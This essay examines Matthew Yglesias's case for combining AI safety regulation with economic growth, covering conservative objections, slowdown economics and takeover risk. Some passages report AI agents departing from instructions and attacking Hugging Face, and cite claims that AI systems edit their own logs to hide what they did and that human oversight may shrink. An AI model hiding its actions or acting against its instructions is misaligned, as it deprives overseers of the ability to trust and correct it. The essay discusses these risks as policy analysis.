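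In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) turned that accusation around. He collected more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left." All nine spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, to Andreessen's firm or to political groups such as Leading the Future. Others had no known industry ties, and a few belonged to people on the left who think fear of AI is industry hype. Johnston found the accounts by searching for these attacks, so his work is better evidence of who spread them than of how many people believed them independently. He grants that the safety side also has well-funded groups.

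### Whether the messengers matter

Yglesias published his answer to such attacks on the day of Trump's posts. He directs it at people of any politics who want to prevent all regulation of AI, and he accuses them of "emotional manipulation tactics." He grants that the people who first worried about superintelligence are "eccentric people," but argues that early concern was bound to look odd whether or not the danger was real, so their oddness is not evidence against them.

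This is a good answer to mockery. Yglesias's appeal to the early worriers' success is less persuasive. They foresaw that AI would become powerful and valuable, and many of them got rich. But a skeptic like Andreessen expects that too and disputes only that AI could turn on people, so the worriers' success in business doesn't show that they are right about the danger.

Yglesias also relies on judgments of character, and his trust in Karnofsky helped draw him to the subject. Most people cannot judge the technical arguments and have to decide whom to believe, so they can reasonably ask whether the people warning them are honest and whether they stand to profit. Financial interests can be much better evidence on both questions than eccentricity is.

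Yglesias writes that safety concerns were a large part of why the modern AI industry exists. In 2015 Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit because they worried that Google would control a powerful and dangerous technology. They had this fear before they had a product, so they can't have invented it to sell the product.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes this case much more fully. He shows that Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This evidence makes it hard to maintain that the companies made up the fear, though a company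 could still exaggerate a fear that its founders sincerely hold.

The accusations also conflict with each other. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." The usual charge is that the companies want regulation to get richer. The same rules can't both bankrupt the companies and enrich them. If Trump is right about the cost, the executives who ask for the rules look more sincere.

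Yglesias says he is not trying to convince skeptics that they should worry, only asking them to argue about the risk itself. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, did something like this in an analysis published in August. It took the potential loss of control over frontier AI seriously but treated the recent security failure as a reason to improve testing environments, not to pause development. Cato argued that attackers can make up for a weaker model with more labor, so defenders need the best models to stay ahead. That is a reasonable point about human attackers, but it doesn't settle what to do if the model itself is the attacker.

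### The conservative case against regulation

The most detailed conservative arguments concern state laws and have little to do with anyone's character. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years, a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Kevin Frazier, who works on AI policy at the University of Texas law school, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, set out the reasons for it in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025). Legislators, most of them in the states, had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of that year. Frazier and Thierer argue that a company operating nationwide might have to follow fifty sets of rules, and that each additional set of reports and audits burdens small companies most.

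They argue that people would still be protected, because states could enforce consumer protection, civil rights and product liability laws against AI companies, as long as those laws applied equally to everyone else. They also cite the early internet. Congress stopped states from blocking telecommunications services in 1996 and limited state taxes on the internet in 1998, without setting up a new regulator. They credit that restraint for the success of American technology.

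Lost innovation is harder to see, because nobody can point to a company that never started. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer cite a forecast that Colorado's AI law would lead to the loss of more than 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion in output. They add that even a simple change to a privacy policy may cost a startup more than $6,000 in legal fees. Colorado's Democratic governor signed the law but admitted it would create a "complex compliance regime."

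The capture argument builds on these costs. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, advises policymakers who fear Big Tech to consider why Anthropic is calling for regulation, since established firms have the legal departments to handle it and poorly funded startups don't. Amodei could believe his own warnings and still support rules that protect his company from competitors, so neither Alexander's evidence nor Yglesias's history rebuts this version of the argument.

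Thierer cited the race with China when he told a House subcommittee in September 2025, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, that a patchwork of state rules would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" just as the race was getting underway. The Washington Examiner's March 2026 editorial, *Trump’s unified approach is the right AI regulatory path*, supported a single federal framework for the same reason. Sacks has also attacked federal oversight, accusing Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI," a reference to the state driver's license offices notorious for their lines. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

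Yglesias's replies to Vance and to the attacks on safetyists don't address much of this. In the Vance essay he doesn't discuss state AI laws or say whether Congress should override them. His defense of eccentric people has no bearing on whether a startup can afford to comply, or on whether existing liability law is enough. He had largely accepted the point about China in his 2022 essay on Skynet. He would presumably take the capture argument seriously too, since he has spent years complaining about regulations that protect established interests.

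Most of these arguments are much stronger against rules on hiring software or chatbots than against rules meant to prevent a catastrophe. Product liability makes a company pay after it has done harm, which is no use if the harm kills everyone and not much use if the damages exceed what the company owns. The patchwork argument is a reason to have one national rule instead of fifty state rules, but not a reason to have no rule. Only the argument about China is just as strong against rules meant to prevent a catastrophe, because American caution would accomplish little if a less careful government built the same system a year later.

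### The split on the right

Republican politicians did not rally behind the moratorium. The Senate removed it from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1, and a later attempt to put a similar provision into a defense bill also failed, according to CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*. On December 11, 2025, Trump then signed an executive order that lets his administration sue states whose AI laws go too far, according to The American Spectator's *AI is Facing Death by 50 State Regulatory Cuts*, which approves of the order.

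Some conservative institutions want federal limits on AI before Congress takes any power from the states. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that America will lose to China if nobody uses American technology, and that people will use AI more readily if common-sense federal standards give them a reason to trust it. Two months after its editorial for a single framework, the Washington Examiner published the essay *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026), which notes that conservatives have often passed laws to protect things they value, such as the family, when markets did not. Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, told Reuters that the security risks justified at least a basic regulatory framework, as PYMNTS reported in August 2026.

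Others object to AI on religious and moral grounds. In *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, Ehrett (2026) describes how technology executives and social conservatives united behind Trump in 2025 and split within a year. He thinks the split was inevitable because the two groups disagree about what a human being is, and AI accelerationism made that disagreement impossible to ignore.

Staff at *The American Conservative* disagree about AI. Nicastro, a senior editor, complains that the White House has made beating China its main rationale and effective altruism an "internal boogeyman" to blame for any doubts. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, Day (2026), another senior editor, sides with Ezra Klein, with whom he rarely agrees, against a developing right-wing consensus that "AI doomerism" is dumb or worse. The magazine's executive director disagrees with both editors. Day argues that AI agents have already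 departed from their instructions and threatened computer systems on which the physical world depends, citing the Hugging Face attack. He judges the danger without regard to who else believes in it, as Yglesias asked the other side to do.

Trump has also changed his position. In July 2026, when a reporter asked about the OpenAI attacks, he told the Daily Signal, "We're looking at controls," though he did not want them to put the United States behind China. Six weeks later he called the danger a hoax. Even then, ABC News reported, he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

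## How he combines caution with support for growth

### Rules that make a technology usable

Yglesias blames regulation for crippling nuclear power but still wants it regulated. In the Slow Boring essay on the techno-optimist's fallacy, he warns readers who are angry at the anti-nuclear movement against "embracing the 180 degree opposite position." In his view, the activists drastically overstated the danger of reactors and the difficulty of storing waste, but both problems are real, and it would be really bad if plants flushed their waste down the toilet. He wants rules loose enough that utilities don't fall back on more dangerous sources of energy, but not a free-for-all. He also notes that nobody can buy a tactical nuclear weapon at Walmart, and he is glad that conservatives accept this limit on the Second Amendment.

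This suggests that a supporter of growth can judge a rule by comparing the harm it prevents with the harm from whatever people do instead. Coal smoke kills people, so a rule that makes reactors slightly safer but much more expensive can lead to more deaths if people burn coal instead. But the same test sometimes favors strict rules, because without them people may not use a technology at all. Fewer families would live in high-rises without building codes. Yglesias makes the same point with his comparisons to fire departments and electricity regulation. If safeguards make most technology usable, as he thinks, then some safety rules add to growth. A bank, for example, has more reason to buy AI agents if it can trust them not to break into other companies' computers.

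A legislator could accept all of this and still not know how strict a particular rule should be. Supporters of the nuclear rules that Yglesias deplores also thought they were making nuclear technology safe enough to use.

### Taxes, roads and pensions

Yglesias is more specific about what governments should do if AI turns out to be a large but ordinary economic change. His proposals, from the Slow Boring essay about Vance, mostly concern externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction.

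AI is raising the demand for electricity. Yglesias criticizes the Trump administration for pretending that air pollution doesn't exist, but he also opposes effectively banning data centers to meet "arbitrary climate targets." He would instead tax pollution and tax useful activity much more lightly. A data center could then use as much power as its owner was willing to pay for, including the cost of the damage from pollution, and the owner would have a reason to look for cleaner sources.

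Self-driving cars create a similar problem. If people can read or sleep during a long drive, they will drive more, and traffic may get so bad that they spend more time in the car without traveling any farther. The standard remedy is congestion pricing, a charge for using crowded roads at busy times. Yglesias says an engineer can reasonably dismiss this problem because the solution is well known, but a politician has to enact it. New York adopted a limited version only after a "titanic political struggle," and the Trump administration kept threatening to end it. Yglesias also wants cities to rewrite their parking rules. A self-driving car can drop off its passengers and park somewhere else, but that saves little land if the city still requires every new building to have its own parking spaces.

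He also worries about Social Security and Medicare, the American programs that pay for older people's pensions and medical care. Both depend on payroll taxes, so they could run short of money during a boom if AI makes the country richer but reduces the share of income that goes to workers.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a country's income is $100 and workers earn $60 of it. A 10 percent payroll tax raises $6, exactly enough to pay for pensions. AI then raises national income to $150, while total wages fall to $54. The tax now raises only $5.40, so the pension fund is 60 cents short even though national income has grown by half. A 4 percent tax on all income would raise the full $6.

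Yglesias calls this a "dumb, avoidable problem," but he doesn't say which tax should replace the lost revenue. Pollution taxes and congestion charges would bring in some money, but they are an unreliable way to fund pensions because they raise less as people pollute less and avoid crowded roads.

This is a change of emphasis from "The Automation Myth," the 2015 Vox essay in which Yglesias worried about too little automation. The reader who mentioned it in the comments recalled that Yglesias had then imagined robots allowing people to work less and perhaps claim Social Security earlier. A decade later he was asking how Social Security would be funded. The two essays are compatible, as the reader thought they might be, because Yglesias still wants the extra output but has noticed that the tax system might fail to pass it on to retired people.

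He also expects growth to be uneven. Agatha Christie recalled that as a young woman she could not imagine being too poor to have servants or rich enough to own a car. Factories later made cars cheap, while rising wages made servants expensive, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Yglesias thinks AI could make housing more expensive in the same way. It is likely to automate office work before construction, where productivity has generally been falling since the 1960s, and it won't remove the rules that keep builders out of expensive cities. Digital entertainment might become nearly free while homes become even scarcer. He therefore thinks preparing for AI requires less regulation of housing.

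Yglesias admits to "a bit of a trick" here, since he already favored these policies ten or fifteen years earlier. He also writes that his ideas "aren't good enough or creative enough," and he leaves open how to tax an economy that needs little labor or what copyright should mean when anyone can generate passable video. More seriously, none of these policies would make a superintelligence safer. They show that he wants to manage the side effects of growth, which is a different kind of caution from slowing AI down to prevent a catastrophe.

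### Whether the economy could survive a slowdown

A reader raised the second kind of caution in September 2026. He favored an international agreement to slow AI down but feared that it would burst a bubble and wreck the economy, and that politicians would therefore keep racing. Yglesias answered the economic question but set aside how to govern AI.

Yglesias has often seen people note that data-center construction made up a very large share of recent economic growth and conclude that growth would have been far lower without it. He calls this partial equilibrium thinking, which means looking at one change while holding the rest of the economy fixed. He suspects the Trump administration reasoned this way when it presented itself as the industry's greatest friend instead of reassuring voters about electricity prices.

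Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an economy grows from $1,000 to $1,030, and that $10 of the increase is data-center construction. Subtracting that $10 would put growth at 2 percent instead of 3. But the industry hires electricians and engineers whom other employers want, and borrows money that other companies could have used. If those workers and that money would otherwise have produced $8 worth of apartments and factories, growth without the data centers would have been 2.8 percent. Losing them would then reduce growth by 0.2 percentage points instead of a full point. Yglesias writes in his caption to the article that the resources now devoted to AI "would not otherwise sit idle."

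That is more convincing over several years than over several months. An electrician can wire apartments as well as data centers, but somebody has to finance the apartments and get permission to build them, and Yglesias has often complained about how long that takes. Specialized chips may have no other good use. If the workers find nothing else to do in the first year, the simple subtraction is right for that year.

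Falling share prices would do further harm in the meantime. If AI shares lost $5 trillion and their owners cut spending by 3 cents for every dollar lost, spending would fall by $150 billion. That is half a percent of output in a $30 trillion economy, and the drop would come just as construction workers were looking for new jobs. A central bank could cut interest rates, but lower rates also take time to work. So Yglesias has good grounds for saying that the economy could survive a slowdown, but a recession along the way is quite possible.

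Slower improvement in AI models would not necessarily stop the construction, however. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, argues in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that AI agents use so much computing power that the industry needs all the capacity it is building. If he is right, companies would keep building data centers to run the models they already have, and the crash the reader fears would be less likely. Thompson opposes a slowdown but thinks one would suit the leading AI companies by giving them time to deal with problems that have built up as their models improved so quickly. He means this partly as a warning about their interests, though he believes their concern for safety is sincere.

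### The September 2026 plan and the question of speed

Four days after that answer, Yglesias published "A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I." In it, he explains why Coxon's resignation matters and why most people in the industry who share Coxon's fears are not quitting. He also wants to tell AI professionals with safety concerns what to do, and to set out the right "order of operations" for preventing "a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement."

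Yglesias's last aim is much narrower than stopping AI. According to Noah Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who worked on it. Amodei's proposal from the same week was closer to Yglesias's aim. He wanted companies to "pace the frontier," meaning to improve their most capable models slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up.

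Yglesias also describes a change of mind among safety advocates. OpenAI's name reflects an early belief in openness, but safety advocates now widely agree that total openness is undesirable and that companies should test models privately before releasing them. Caution does have a downside here, because outside developers can build on an open model without asking permission.

Some supporters of growth think developing AI faster is safer. *AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, compares AI development to crossing a dangerous area, where it is better to move quickly than to linger. If safe AI requires ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty shortens the time at risk.

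The argument that speed reduces risk depends on where the danger comes from. If each year carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 5 percent over five years and 18 percent over twenty, so moving faster makes the transition much safer. But if the danger comes from switching on each new system, ten steps at 1 percent each carry a total risk of almost 10 percent at any speed. If haste doubles the risk of each step because nobody has time for proper tests, the total rises to 18 percent. People who fear recursive self-improvement mostly have these last two cases in mind.

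The newsletter also argues that richer societies can afford more safety. That fits Yglesias's view well, and it supports growth in general more than it supports hurrying this one technology. Venkatesh Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) defends pacing on accelerationist grounds, with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI."

### The objection from liberty

Ben Thompson would object to a slowdown even if it cost nothing. Manton Reece (2026), a blogger who was not sure he agreed, quotes the end of Thompson's September 14 newsletter. Thompson finds national or global regulation of intelligence so off-putting that he would "rather roll the dice and bet on humans figuring it out." He adds that "surviving isn't everything" and that living freely also matters a lot.

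A week later, Thompson blamed the fear of doomsday on a philosophy that gives everyone who might ever exist the same moral weight as people alive today. He thinks that so many possible lives would outweigh every other concern, making innovation impossible and freedom "intolerable." He prefers to doubt that anyone can foresee the future and to trust humanity to solve problems as they arise. He quotes New Hampshire's state motto, "Live Free or Die," in answer to the possibility that this leads to disaster.

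Yglesias's case doesn't depend on that philosophy, because extinction would kill everyone now alive. The motto also suits a person who risks his own life better than a company that risks everybody's. And nobody can be very confident that humanity will figure it out if the future is unforeseeable.

Thompson's argument about power is stronger. To enforce limits on AI worldwide, governments would have to know who owned large numbers of advanced chips and how those chips were used, and officials could abuse that knowledge. Fire codes don't require anything similar. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, since international inspectors track uranium and plutonium without most people noticing. Limits on AI might be just as unobtrusive as long as only a few companies with enormous data centers can build the most dangerous systems. If ordinary computers could one day build them too, governments would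 have to watch far more people.

Yglesias's own account of nuclear power also supports Thompson's case, because anyone who accepts it has reason to ask what would stop regulators from doing the same to AI.

### Accidents that nobody can learn from

Fire codes improved because survivors changed the rules after buildings burned down. That method fails if the first serious accident kills everyone. Yglesias wrote in 2024 that powerful technologies can doom humanity "if, and only if, we plow ahead in a totally heedless way," but some safety researchers think they could do so even if we are not totally heedless.

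The best-known of them work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) present MIRI's case that AI will not stop improving at the human level, and that a superintelligent system would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. They expect that building one with anything like current methods would end in human extinction. If they are right, even a careful company would fail. They think a sufficiently aggressive policy could still avert the catastrophe, but they mean something much stronger than a building code.

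Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the opposite premise in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They consider AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. They accept that it may transform society, but they object to treating it as something like a separate species. Yglesias's comparisons, including the one with electricity, are most reliable if they are right, which is awkward for him because he criticizes people who see AI as normal.

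People also have to notice accidents to learn from them. The cyberattack on Hugging Face did limited damage and frightened many people, so it was the sort of failure regulators can learn from. But Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, observes that AI systems can already edit their own logs to hide what they have done. She adds that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to have AI do most of the work on new AI systems, with people eventually reduced to reading results and reports. Under that plan, human oversight would shrink as the systems became more powerful.

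Yglesias gave part of an answer in 2022, when he drew a lesson from *Terminator 2*: people must worry about a dangerous system before they create it. Reactor licensing works roughly this way, since regulators examine a design before anyone switches the plant on, so it is a better model for superintelligence than fire codes. But nobody yet knows what test a superintelligence would have to pass, whereas engineers understand how a reactor can fail.

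### Noah Smith's different priority

Noah Smith, an economics blogger who also favors growth, supports strong precautions without focusing on recursive self-improvement. On the day Yglesias published his plan, Smith wrote that both skeptics and China needed to be "properly scared," whereas Yglesias was not trying to convert skeptics.

By November, Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, had come to doubt that this was the right debate to have. An intelligence explosion is the runaway progress that recursive self-improvement might cause. Smith summarizes the case against it by the writer Ramez Naam, who argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of AI research and that each further advance will require far more computing power and money. On the other side, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps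 80 percent of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Smith cautions that METR relied on nonpublic data, so outsiders have to guess how much to believe.

This dispute matters a lot to a plan for preventing a sprint to recursive self-improvement. If Naam is right, there is less need to hurry. But Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, discuss a danger that exists whether or not Naam is right. Smith fears that people will use AI to design pathogens deadlier than anything in nature, and he considers this the most pressing issue facing humanity. AI can also help with vaccines and early warning, but a human body is much harder to patch than a computer program, so he wants to prevent anyone from making such weapons.

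A number of biologists think he exaggerates. Smith replies that experts keep underestimating AI in their own fields. In October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but AI proved it within weeks. Experts' median forecast was that AI would match a top team of virologists on troubleshooting tests in 2030, but it had already done so by April 2025. These examples make it risky to wait for proof that AI can design a doomsday virus, though they don't show that it can, as Smith more or less admits when he says that biology is not mathematics.

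Smith would therefore judge precautions by what AI will be able to do once society has built its defenses, rather than what it can do today. That standard is also hard for Yglesias's domestic proposals to meet. He had wanted congestion pricing for more than a decade before driverless taxis arrived, and New York had barely managed to adopt it.
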